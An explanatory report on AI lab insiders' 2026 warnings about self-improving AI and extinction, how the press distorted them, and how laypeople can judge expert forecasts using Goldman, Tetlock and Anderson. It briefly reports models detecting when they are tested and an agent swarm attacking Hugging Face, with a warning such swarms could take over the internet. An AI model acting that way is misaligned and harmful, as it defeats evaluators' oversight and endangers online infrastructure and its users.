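Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said "the people building AI" earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

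He was reporting other people's beliefs, and he gave a deadline but no probability. He had worked at both companies and heard many colleagues talk, so an outsider has little reason to doubt that some of them said what he reported. It is much harder to judge from inside one team how many of them think so. His own posts raise some doubt. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is an odd description of people who sincerely believe their work could kill everyone within a few years, though people can hold a belief without dwelling on it.

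The Associated Press reported a weaker version of Coxon's claim. Its story, which ran as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said he had warned that "some" people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. This was inaccurate, since Coxon had not limited his claim to "some" of them. But the weaker claim is easier to defend, because a few examples are enough to prove it.

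Fortune reported in its headline that Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He described one thing he had seen firsthand, that models detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The headline could lead readers to think that he had witnessed particular wrongdoing, when his main warning was a forecast.

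Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. He also did not think private companies should be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

### His colleagues' replies

Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement about safety from the frontier labs since 2023. It was unusual because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon.

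Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade in a reply to Coxon that began by calling Coxon correct. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. But he said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Stanciuc retold this as Anthropic not being on a path to finding a plan, which dropped the word "clearly" and turned Hubinger's doubt into a definite claim.

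Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this "could happen in the next few years". He gave no probability. He also said that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, the most alarmed staff also know the most about their companies' plans, which would be a reason to take their alarm seriously. But this is one manager's impression of his colleagues, and only a survey by rank could confirm it.

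Amodei's reply is the hardest to interpret. According to the blogger paddo, he wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Paddo concluded that "the disagreement was never about the facts", but the quote doesn't establish this because Amodei didn't specify which parts he disagreed with. Coxon had made claims about staff beliefs, the danger, the deadline and Anthropic's conduct. Amodei could have accepted most of them and still thought the end of the decade was too early.

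Neither Nolan nor Axios quoted a lab employee who thought Coxon was wrong about the danger. This doesn't show that all lab employees agreed with him, since anyone who thought the warning overblown had little to gain by joining an argument in front of 169 million viewers. Some comments on the July letter were much calmer. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely, though he took the risk of catastrophe seriously. An anonymous Google employee wanted more time for research "even if the risk is very low".

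Journalists also conflated the different time periods. Coxon had said the end of the decade, about four years away, Hubinger had said the next decade, which runs to 2036, and Marks had said the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three correctly but opened by saying they had warned of destruction "this decade". Two days later Solender, also at Axios, wrote that Anthropic insiders had warned of the end of humanity "in the next decade". The summary of paddo's post put Hubinger's 10% in "this decade", which assigns the same risk to a period less than half as long.

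It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a figure with a deadline as if it had none. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and called the two figures close. In the survey, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. But the survey figure, as Nolan reported it, had no deadline. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster ever happening could also think the chance by 2036 is tiny.

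### Risk is not a timeline

Like Hubinger, Marks and Amodei gave no date for automated AI research. Hubinger came closest in a follow-up quoted by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. The remark suggests his timeline had shortened, but it includes neither his earlier estimate nor his new one.

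Hubinger's 10% estimate reveals little about his timeline. If all the risk comes from superintelligence, the chance of extinction by 2036 is the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone by 2036 if it does. A person who gives it a 90% chance of arriving in time and a 12% chance of then killing everyone gets a total of about 11%. A person who thinks it much less likely to arrive in time, at 25%, but gives it a 45% chance of then killing everyone gets about the same total. Hubinger's estimate requires only a chance above 10% that superintelligence arrives within the decade.

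Coxon's statement requires even less, because he said only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Superintelligence only has to be possible by then, not likely. The inference doesn't work in the other direction either, because someone can expect AI to automate research next year and still think the resulting systems will be safe.

Axios wrote that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat, which is a helpful correction. It summarized the insiders as saying that the technology kept improving faster than they had thought possible and "will soon be able to self-improve". The posts it quoted from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks used "could" several times. Axios replaced this with "will soon", adding a forecast that they had not made in those posts.

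The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the warnings with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presents two employees' fears as a threat by their company. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the resignation in its database of AI incidents and hazards. The AI-generated summary in that entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), describes Hubinger as "admitting" that Anthropic lacks a clear solution. A later writer could cite the entry as an official record of a danger, though the OECD states that entries do not represent its views.

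### The response in Congress

Within three days of Coxon's posts, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed the special session, and the "kill switch" bill came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee. Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance, although some members feared it would intrude on existing committees.

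These proposals respond to the claim about danger, and none depends on a date for automated research. The schedule in Congress also gave little sign that members expected short timelines. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York called it a top priority for the next Congress. Waiting until 2027 would leave little time to pass a law and put it into effect if AI were doing its own research by the end of that year.

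Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the matter "so straightforward" because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". The July comments don't fit that claim well. Krisciunas was wary of government, and Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped any new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

The senior Democrat who said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" did not specify which claim was wrong, but probably meant that AI will not kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what AI developers believe, and Hubinger and Marks had just confirmed that it was true of themselves and said it was true of others. Coxon and the lawmaker could both be right, since developers can sincerely believe in a danger that doesn't exist.

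The table sets the main statements beside one retelling of each.

| What was said | By how many | Date given | What was reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | 1,171 signers on July 29 | None | "Recent advances suggest" they may be approaching it (Le360) |
| The US should support work on tools for pacing AI | The same signers | None | Staff urged the government to slow AI down (CNN, on ABC7) |
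| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Coxon | By the end of the decade | "Some" working on AI believe it could threaten human life (AP, in Fortune) |
| The chance that AI kills all humans is above 10% | Hubinger | Within the next decade | Above 10% "this decade" (paddo) |
| AI developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | Marks | Possibly in the next few years | One of three warnings about "this decade" (Axios) |
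| He agrees with Coxon much more than he disagrees | Amodei | None | They never disagreed about the facts (paddo) |

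## When is it reasonable for a non-expert to defer to experts?

A senator could check the news reports against the July letter or Coxon's posts, but would find it much harder to judge whether AI is close to automating AI research. The senator therefore has to decide whom to believe. Philosophers have long argued about how to do this well. Some think a layperson who relies on an expert is trusting blindly. Others think people may accept what they hear unless they have a reason not to, but this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other.

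Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a widely cited paper on choosing between rival experts, offers a more hopeful view. Laypeople can often learn about the speaker even when they can't assess the subject. Suppose your eyes are closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you can stop believing them even if you know nothing about cars.

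### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five things a layperson can consider: the arguments experts give, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are hard for a layperson to judge directly, because they usually depend on claims that only specialists can check. But a layperson can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, since a trained debater can produce those too. The test also requires that critics be able to examine the argument. They can respond to Clark because he published his reasons for the 60% forecast, but they can't question Klein's anonymous contacts.

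Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional qualifications and jobs. Goldman treated these as a form of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that someone has mastered the methods they consider important. A research job at Anthropic therefore shows that other capable researchers thought the person would do the job well. Most staff aren't hired to forecast, although OpenAI did employ Kokotajlo to do so.

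Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because interests can also distort sincere opinions. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, since the other experts one might consult probably share it.

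Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy. Proven experts can then vouch for others whose records are harder to check. For AI timelines there is little to check so far because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

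### Building something and predicting when it will arrive

Technical achievements also count as a track record. Goldman gave the example of landing a spacecraft on the Moon, which can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to succeed by guesswork. The engineers who managed it had clearly mastered spaceflight. It is less clear that they could have predicted the date ten years earlier, since that also depended on budgets, politics and accidents. Similarly, training a powerful AI model proves that a team can train models, but the date of automated AI research also depends on chip supply, regulation and technical problems that nobody has run into yet.

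The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing whether knowing a subject makes people good at predicting it. He recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was on a scale from 0 to 10, for example whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock then scored their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. He also scored their discrimination, which is how well they could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

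The experts made about 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, reported that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they had given little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their sure things did not.

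The experts' accuracy depended on how they thought, not on their qualifications or access to classified information. The better forecasters drew on many sources and methods and were comfortable with uncertainty, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The finding about classified information is a reason not to assume that people with secret information forecast better. But unreleased AI models may be more informative about AI than intelligence reports are about elections.

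In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said that ignoring experts completely is dangerous and that people who cite his book as a reason to do so have misread it. The specialists he studied struggled to predict better than experts from other fields, but those experts were also well informed. Gardner and Tetlock thought that extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, so someone who knows nothing about a subject can't assume they would do as well.

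A smaller study found that specialists sometimes have an advantage, even over long periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

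| Topic | Specialists' average score | Others' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would openly become nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which national borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, while the small difference on borders was not statistically significant. The samples were tiny, and only 15 of the 47 people who answered the nuclear questions were specialists. The study also tested whether experts exaggerate the dangers that make their field important. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so they had less to gain from exaggerating than someone speaking in public.

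Experts are more likely to forecast well if they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, according to Gardner and Tetlock, because they make explicit predictions and soon see the results. Even so, they can forecast reliably only a few days ahead. AI researchers quickly learn whether an experiment worked, but they can't know for certain whether a forecast about 2028 was right until then.

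Forecasting also takes skills unrelated to the subject, such as combining probabilities over time. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If each year is independent, the chance over a century is about 63%, but some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others leave the figure at 1%. An engineer who is excellent at training models could easily make either mistake about a timeline.

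Unlike Tetlock's experts, lab staff are working to bring about the event they are predicting. They know what their companies plan to try next, while a political scientist forecasting a coup usually doesn't know the plotters' plans. But people often underestimate how long their own projects will take.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wanted to show that voters can judge whether to trust scientists on subjects like climate change. Her paper *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers a checklist that someone with a high school education and an internet connection could use. A 2026 paper from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, applies her criteria to how journalists choose experts.

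She asked whether speakers are expert, honest and willing to answer criticism. To judge expertise, she ranked people on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the field in question. The weight their word deserves rises especially steeply once they publish research in the field. This standard is easier to apply to climate science than to AI companies, which keep much of their research private. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.

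Laypeople can judge responses to criticism without understanding the science. Anderson imagined someone who says there are no fossils linking one species to another. A paleontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist. Anderson also distrusted people who take their ideas to the press or politicians before presenting them to other experts.

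She advised laypeople to accept a conclusion if most of the trustworthy experts agree on it and those experts come from diverse backgrounds, and to suspend judgement until then. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but it is harder for a legislature to follow, because doing nothing while the experts argue is also a policy choice.

Anderson recommended checking for expert consensus through reviews of published research, representative surveys of experts and statements from leading scientific bodies. Lists of signatures can be very misleading. By 2008, opponents of mainstream climate science claimed 31,072 signers for their Oregon Petition, but only 3,697 of those signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found only one active researcher, and six who said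 they would no longer sign.

The signers of the July 2026 letter work much closer to their subject than most of the Oregon signers did to theirs. But the same questions apply, and readers can't answer them for the 267 people who signed anonymously.

### Why agreement can count for less than it seems

Even if every signer is an expert, a thousand of them may not provide much more evidence than a few if their views come from the same source. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more about the subject by asking the followers.

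He used probability to show why. Suppose you start out giving a 50% probability to the claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. One expert believes the claim, and you think she is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Your probability should rise to 75%. If an equally reliable colleague reached the same conclusion independently, it should rise to 90%. But if the colleague would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, it should stay at 75%. The same is true if the colleague adopts her view only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the view is true.

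Experts' agreement can count as evidence even if they aren't fully independent of one another. If a colleague listens to an expert's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none, that adds some evidence, because the check could have exposed a mistake. Goldman thought laypeople could often expect scientists to check one another this way. But he also thought people in the same field were very often influenced by the same few leaders, so he didn't assume they were independent.

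Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group. Suppose *n* people each estimate a date. Their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from its expected value. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of *m* independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

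The July letter had 1,171 signers on its second day. They didn't estimate a date, but suppose a group of that size did, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two members' errors. Their estimates would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones (1,171 divided by 352). Adding another thousand people with the same correlation would raise that number by only 0.003, whereas adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise it by 1.

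The result depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.3 is only an illustration. At 0.1 the same group would be worth about 10 independent people, and at 0.01 about 92. The formula also assumes that everyone's estimates are equally noisy and that every pair is equally correlated. In a real company, members of the same team probably share more errors than people who rarely meet, and some employees are much better forecasters than others.

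Tetlock similarly told 80,000 Hours that if several people give an event a 70% chance, the combined forecast should often be higher than 70%. How much higher should depend on how diverse their viewpoints are. People who have different reasons for thinking the event likely have a stronger case together than any of them has alone, but if they all have the same reason, the combined forecast should stay close to 70%.

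### Shared evidence

People may also agree because they are looking at the same good evidence. If ten people read an accurate thermometer, they will all report about the same temperature and be right. The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions, so agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high. Lab staff may expect automation soon because they have all watched AI systems take over more of their work. In that case, it would be unfair to dismiss their agreement as groupthink.

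But if the thermometer reads five degrees too high, all ten people will be wrong by the same amount. Having more people read it helps catch misreadings but doesn't fix the thermometer. So the reply gives outsiders a reason to take a shared view seriously, but they still need to know how good the shared evidence is, and they can't judge that from how many people have seen it.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is false in general. It could fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If hundreds of engineers had worked with several research leaders and come to trust the same one's forecasts, their choice would be some evidence that this leader forecasts well, even if none of them had studied timelines. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had simply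 adopted the views of whoever hired them.

### Which test for which claim?

Lab insiders make several kinds of claims, which need different tests. When Selsam says he barely looks at raw code anymore, the main questions are whether he was in a position to know and whether he is honest. He doesn't have to be good at forecasting. For Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, the same questions apply, but readers also need to check how the company measured it.

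Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is about a group, so the best test is Anderson's representative survey.

For a dated forecast such as Clark's, the forecaster's track record matters most, provided it is a record of forecasting and not only of building AI. When that record is too limited to judge, outsiders have to rely more on the quality of the arguments and on how forecasters respond to critics. They also need to consider the forecasters' interests and whether those who agree reached their views independently. For a target such as OpenAI's March 2028 date, the relevant record is how often the company has met its earlier targets.

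Track records are little help in judging claims that something could happen, because such claims aren't proved wrong if the event doesn't occur. The speaker's arguments matter more, including whether the speaker has answered the best objections. This applies to many warnings about extinction and to Anthropic's essay on self-improvement.

Insiders also recommend policies, such as a slowdown or an international agreement. Anderson argued that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements behind such choices, so a voter who defers to them on the facts can still disagree with them about what to do.

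## Do people at the labs agree on when AI research will be automated?

Anderson advised laypeople to accept a conclusion once most trustworthy experts agree on it. To apply this to timelines, an outsider would need many insiders to have predicted a date for the same event, and few have. The table gives a recent statement from each of ten prominent current and former insiders. Only Musk, Kokotajlo and Clark gave a date for the full automation of AI research, and Musk gave no probability.

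| Person | Employer | Milestone | Date | Probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI | Full automation of AI research | 2027 at the latest | None | Reported September 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Research nonprofit, formerly OpenAI | Automated AI research | 2027 | About 50% | November 2026 |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | A model that trains its own successor without human help | End of 2028 | About 60% | May 2026 |
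| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | None (company target) | September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 or 2029 | None | October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | AI speeding up the development of better AI | Already, since about summer 2026 | None | September 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | Meta | AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence | "Very close" | None | July 2026 |
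| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Automated AI research | None | None | July 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | AI far more powerful than today's | None | None | By September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly Meta | Language models that rival human intelligence | Never | None | June 2026 |

### Different dates or different milestones?

Musk and Clark disagree about the date, since Clark gave full automation only about a 30% chance by Musk's deadline. Kokotajlo is now closer to Musk. All three think AI research will probably be automated before 2029, but calling this a consensus means generalising from three people who chose to publish a forecast.

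Most of the other differences come from the choice of milestone. Clark told Axios that he meant a system you could ask to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave alone. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is less demanding, so someone could expect OpenAI to meet it on time and still think Clark's system was ten years away. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

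Hassabis forecast AGI, which is broader than automated AI research. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that he expected it in two to three years and meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Such a system could presumably do AI research too, so his forecast suggests that AI will be able to automate the field by about 2029. It could happen earlier, since AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success. The forecast came from an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). 24matins wrote that AGI "could" appear by 2028 or even 2029, but put only the earlier year in its headline.

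Amodei describes automation as a process that has already begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He gave no date for the end of that process. His period of 6–12 months was for a different danger, that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Earlier in the year, he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" in just a few years, according to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Like Hassabis's AGI, that is a milestone for AI's abilities in general.

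Amodei's expectations are harder to interpret because he also wants to change the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If he gave full automation a low chance by 2028, he might mean that the technology won't be ready, or that governments will have stopped it. OpenAI's position raises the same problem, because the company is working towards an automated researcher but wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. Forecasters could avoid this confusion by stating whether they assume a slowdown.

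Zhao, Schulman and Sutskever all signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added comments, but none of them gave a date, so their comments do not support a specific year such as 2028. Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, came closest when he wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed even the best people. Schulman wrote that coordination might be needed "as automated AI research accelerates progress", but did not say how far automation would go. Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, wrote that future AI would be extraordinarily powerful compared with anything that exists today.

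LeCun believes that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The remaining 40% in Clark's forecast includes a future much like the one LeCun expects, so the two differ mainly over how likely that future is. LeCun could also be right about human intelligence in general even if language models prove good enough for a narrower job such as AI research.

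### What signatures and surveys can prove

By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed the July letter. That is a lot of people, but it doesn't show what most lab employees think. Suppose *s* of a company's *N* employees sign a statement, and everyone who signs it agrees with it. The remaining employees might all agree too, or none of them might. The share of employees who agree, *p*, can therefore be anywhere in this range:

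s/N ≤ p ≤ 1

Signatures alone don't prove that most of a company's employees agree unless more than half of them signed. By the first evening, 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI had signed. Those would be majorities only if Anthropic had fewer than 1,066 employees and OpenAI fewer than 660, and both companies are much larger than that.

The exact headcount makes little difference to this conclusion. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees, its 533 signers would show that at least 27% agreed. With 4,000 employees the minimum would be 13%, and with 8,000 it would be 7%. The true share depends mostly on the proportion of non-signers who agree, *q*:

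p = s/N + (1 − s/N)q

With 4,000 employees, about 31% of the company would agree if a fifth of the non-signers did, and about 83% if four-fifths did. For a majority of the company to agree, more than about 42% of the non-signers would have to. The list of names doesn't show how many of them do, since some may not have signed because they disagreed, and others because they dislike open letters or were on holiday. For the same reason, sceptics can't use the non-signers as proof that most staff disagree.

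Deciding whom to count is also hard at Google and Meta. Both employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on frontier AI. Counting only AI researchers would make *N* much smaller, but it would also require removing any recruiters and account executives from the list of signers.

These calculations concern agreement with the letter, which gives no date, so the signatures don't show that any staff expect automated AI research by 2028. Each public forecast like Clark's shows that one person does.

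A small random sample would be far more informative. If a pollster picked 100 employees at random, all of them answered, and 70 expected automation by 2028, the share among all employees would probably be between 61% and 79%.

None of the surveys that researchers and companies have published shows what share of lab staff expect AI research to be automated by a particular date. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, a response rate of about 14%. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. The interviewers found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, so the sample was not random. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of the 157 who were not interviewed.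 Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about how they use its models, and cited the results in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's March poll covered only present productivity.

### What insiders agree on

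There is much more agreement about the present. At CSET's July 2025 workshop, experts agreed that frontier companies were already using AI to speed up their research and were using it more as models improved. They also agreed that companies often used new models internally before releasing them.

Evidence for this has grown since then. According to GovAI's paper, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Google has reported that its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

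Anthropic and OpenAI also agree that AI is making research faster, but it is hard to tell by how much. OpenAI wrote that many of its staff had the impression that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, which is a weaker claim than Amodei's "drastically faster". METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate is the best outside check, but Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it applies to well-defined tasks and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

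METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's staff had significant uncertainty about it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) conveyed little of this uncertainty in its summary line, which stated that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year".

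Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. A company can cross this threshold while people are still running the research, so it differs from the milestone in Clark's forecast, though the two are easy to confuse.

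Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, warned in September against treating task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as the same milestone. He also pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's own chart was still at 0%. Even that level seemed to him to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, not AI that builds its successor. OpenAI likewise reported that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

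GovAI's September paper, which Pachocki and Clark co-wrote with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to a shared timeline across rival labs. They wrote that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development "within a few years, and possibly all of it". This is real agreement between senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it goes further than the July letter. But "most" is a much weaker claim than "all", and "a few years" could end in 2028 or 2030. Someone who expected AI to do 60% of the work by 2030 and people to do the rest for decades could also have signed the paper.

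### Where they part ways

The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about how fast automation would advance, how much difference it would make, and whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The workshop report warns that new data may not settle these disagreements, because people with different views also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

Field and colleagues' interviews show how people can draw different conclusions from the rise in AI-written code. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI. If ideas are the bottleneck, the rise is weak evidence that AI will soon replace researchers. One lab researcher took nearly the opposite view, that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research, which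 would make the rise strong evidence.

The current lab researchers in the study mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But the lab researchers disagreed about what kind of change to expect. One compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole that nobody can see past. Another expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working. If the second researcher is right, people at the labs may never agree on a date because automation won't happen at a single moment.

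People who agree on when AI will automate AI research can still disagree about what happens next. GovAI's paper explains much of this disagreement with a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Better software gives a company a larger and faster automated workforce, but further improvements become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the growth in the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. One analysis of historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If it stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

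A shortage of computing power could hinder an intelligence explosion, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Better estimates of *r* would require figures on how companies divide their research spending between human staff, experiments and AI workers, and outsiders mostly have to wait for the companies to release them.

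## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

In December 2024 three computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, urged journalists, policymakers and the AI community to stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology. Industry leaders had long promised that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models on more data, an approach known as scaling. Then news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Within about a month, many insiders were instead saying that progress would come from letting models do more computation before answering. Narayanan and colleagues, who did not claim that scaling was over, objected that insiders had reversed themselves with very little new information, which suggested that they had been guessing like everyone else.

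### The case against deferring

Narayanan and colleagues accepted that AI companies have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models, but thought it gave them an advantage of "at most a few months", which matters little in a three-year forecast. Many companies were close to the state of the art, and some openly shared their models and research, so one company's secrets would not stay secret for long.

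They also thought people overestimate how much companies know, especially about safety. Insiders had long hinted that the public would be more worried if it knew what they knew, but when whistleblowers came forward, they were mostly relying on the same speculation as everyone else. As an exception, they noted in a footnote that whistleblowers did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures. Coxon's resignation in 2026 largely fits the general pattern, since his main warning was a forecast.

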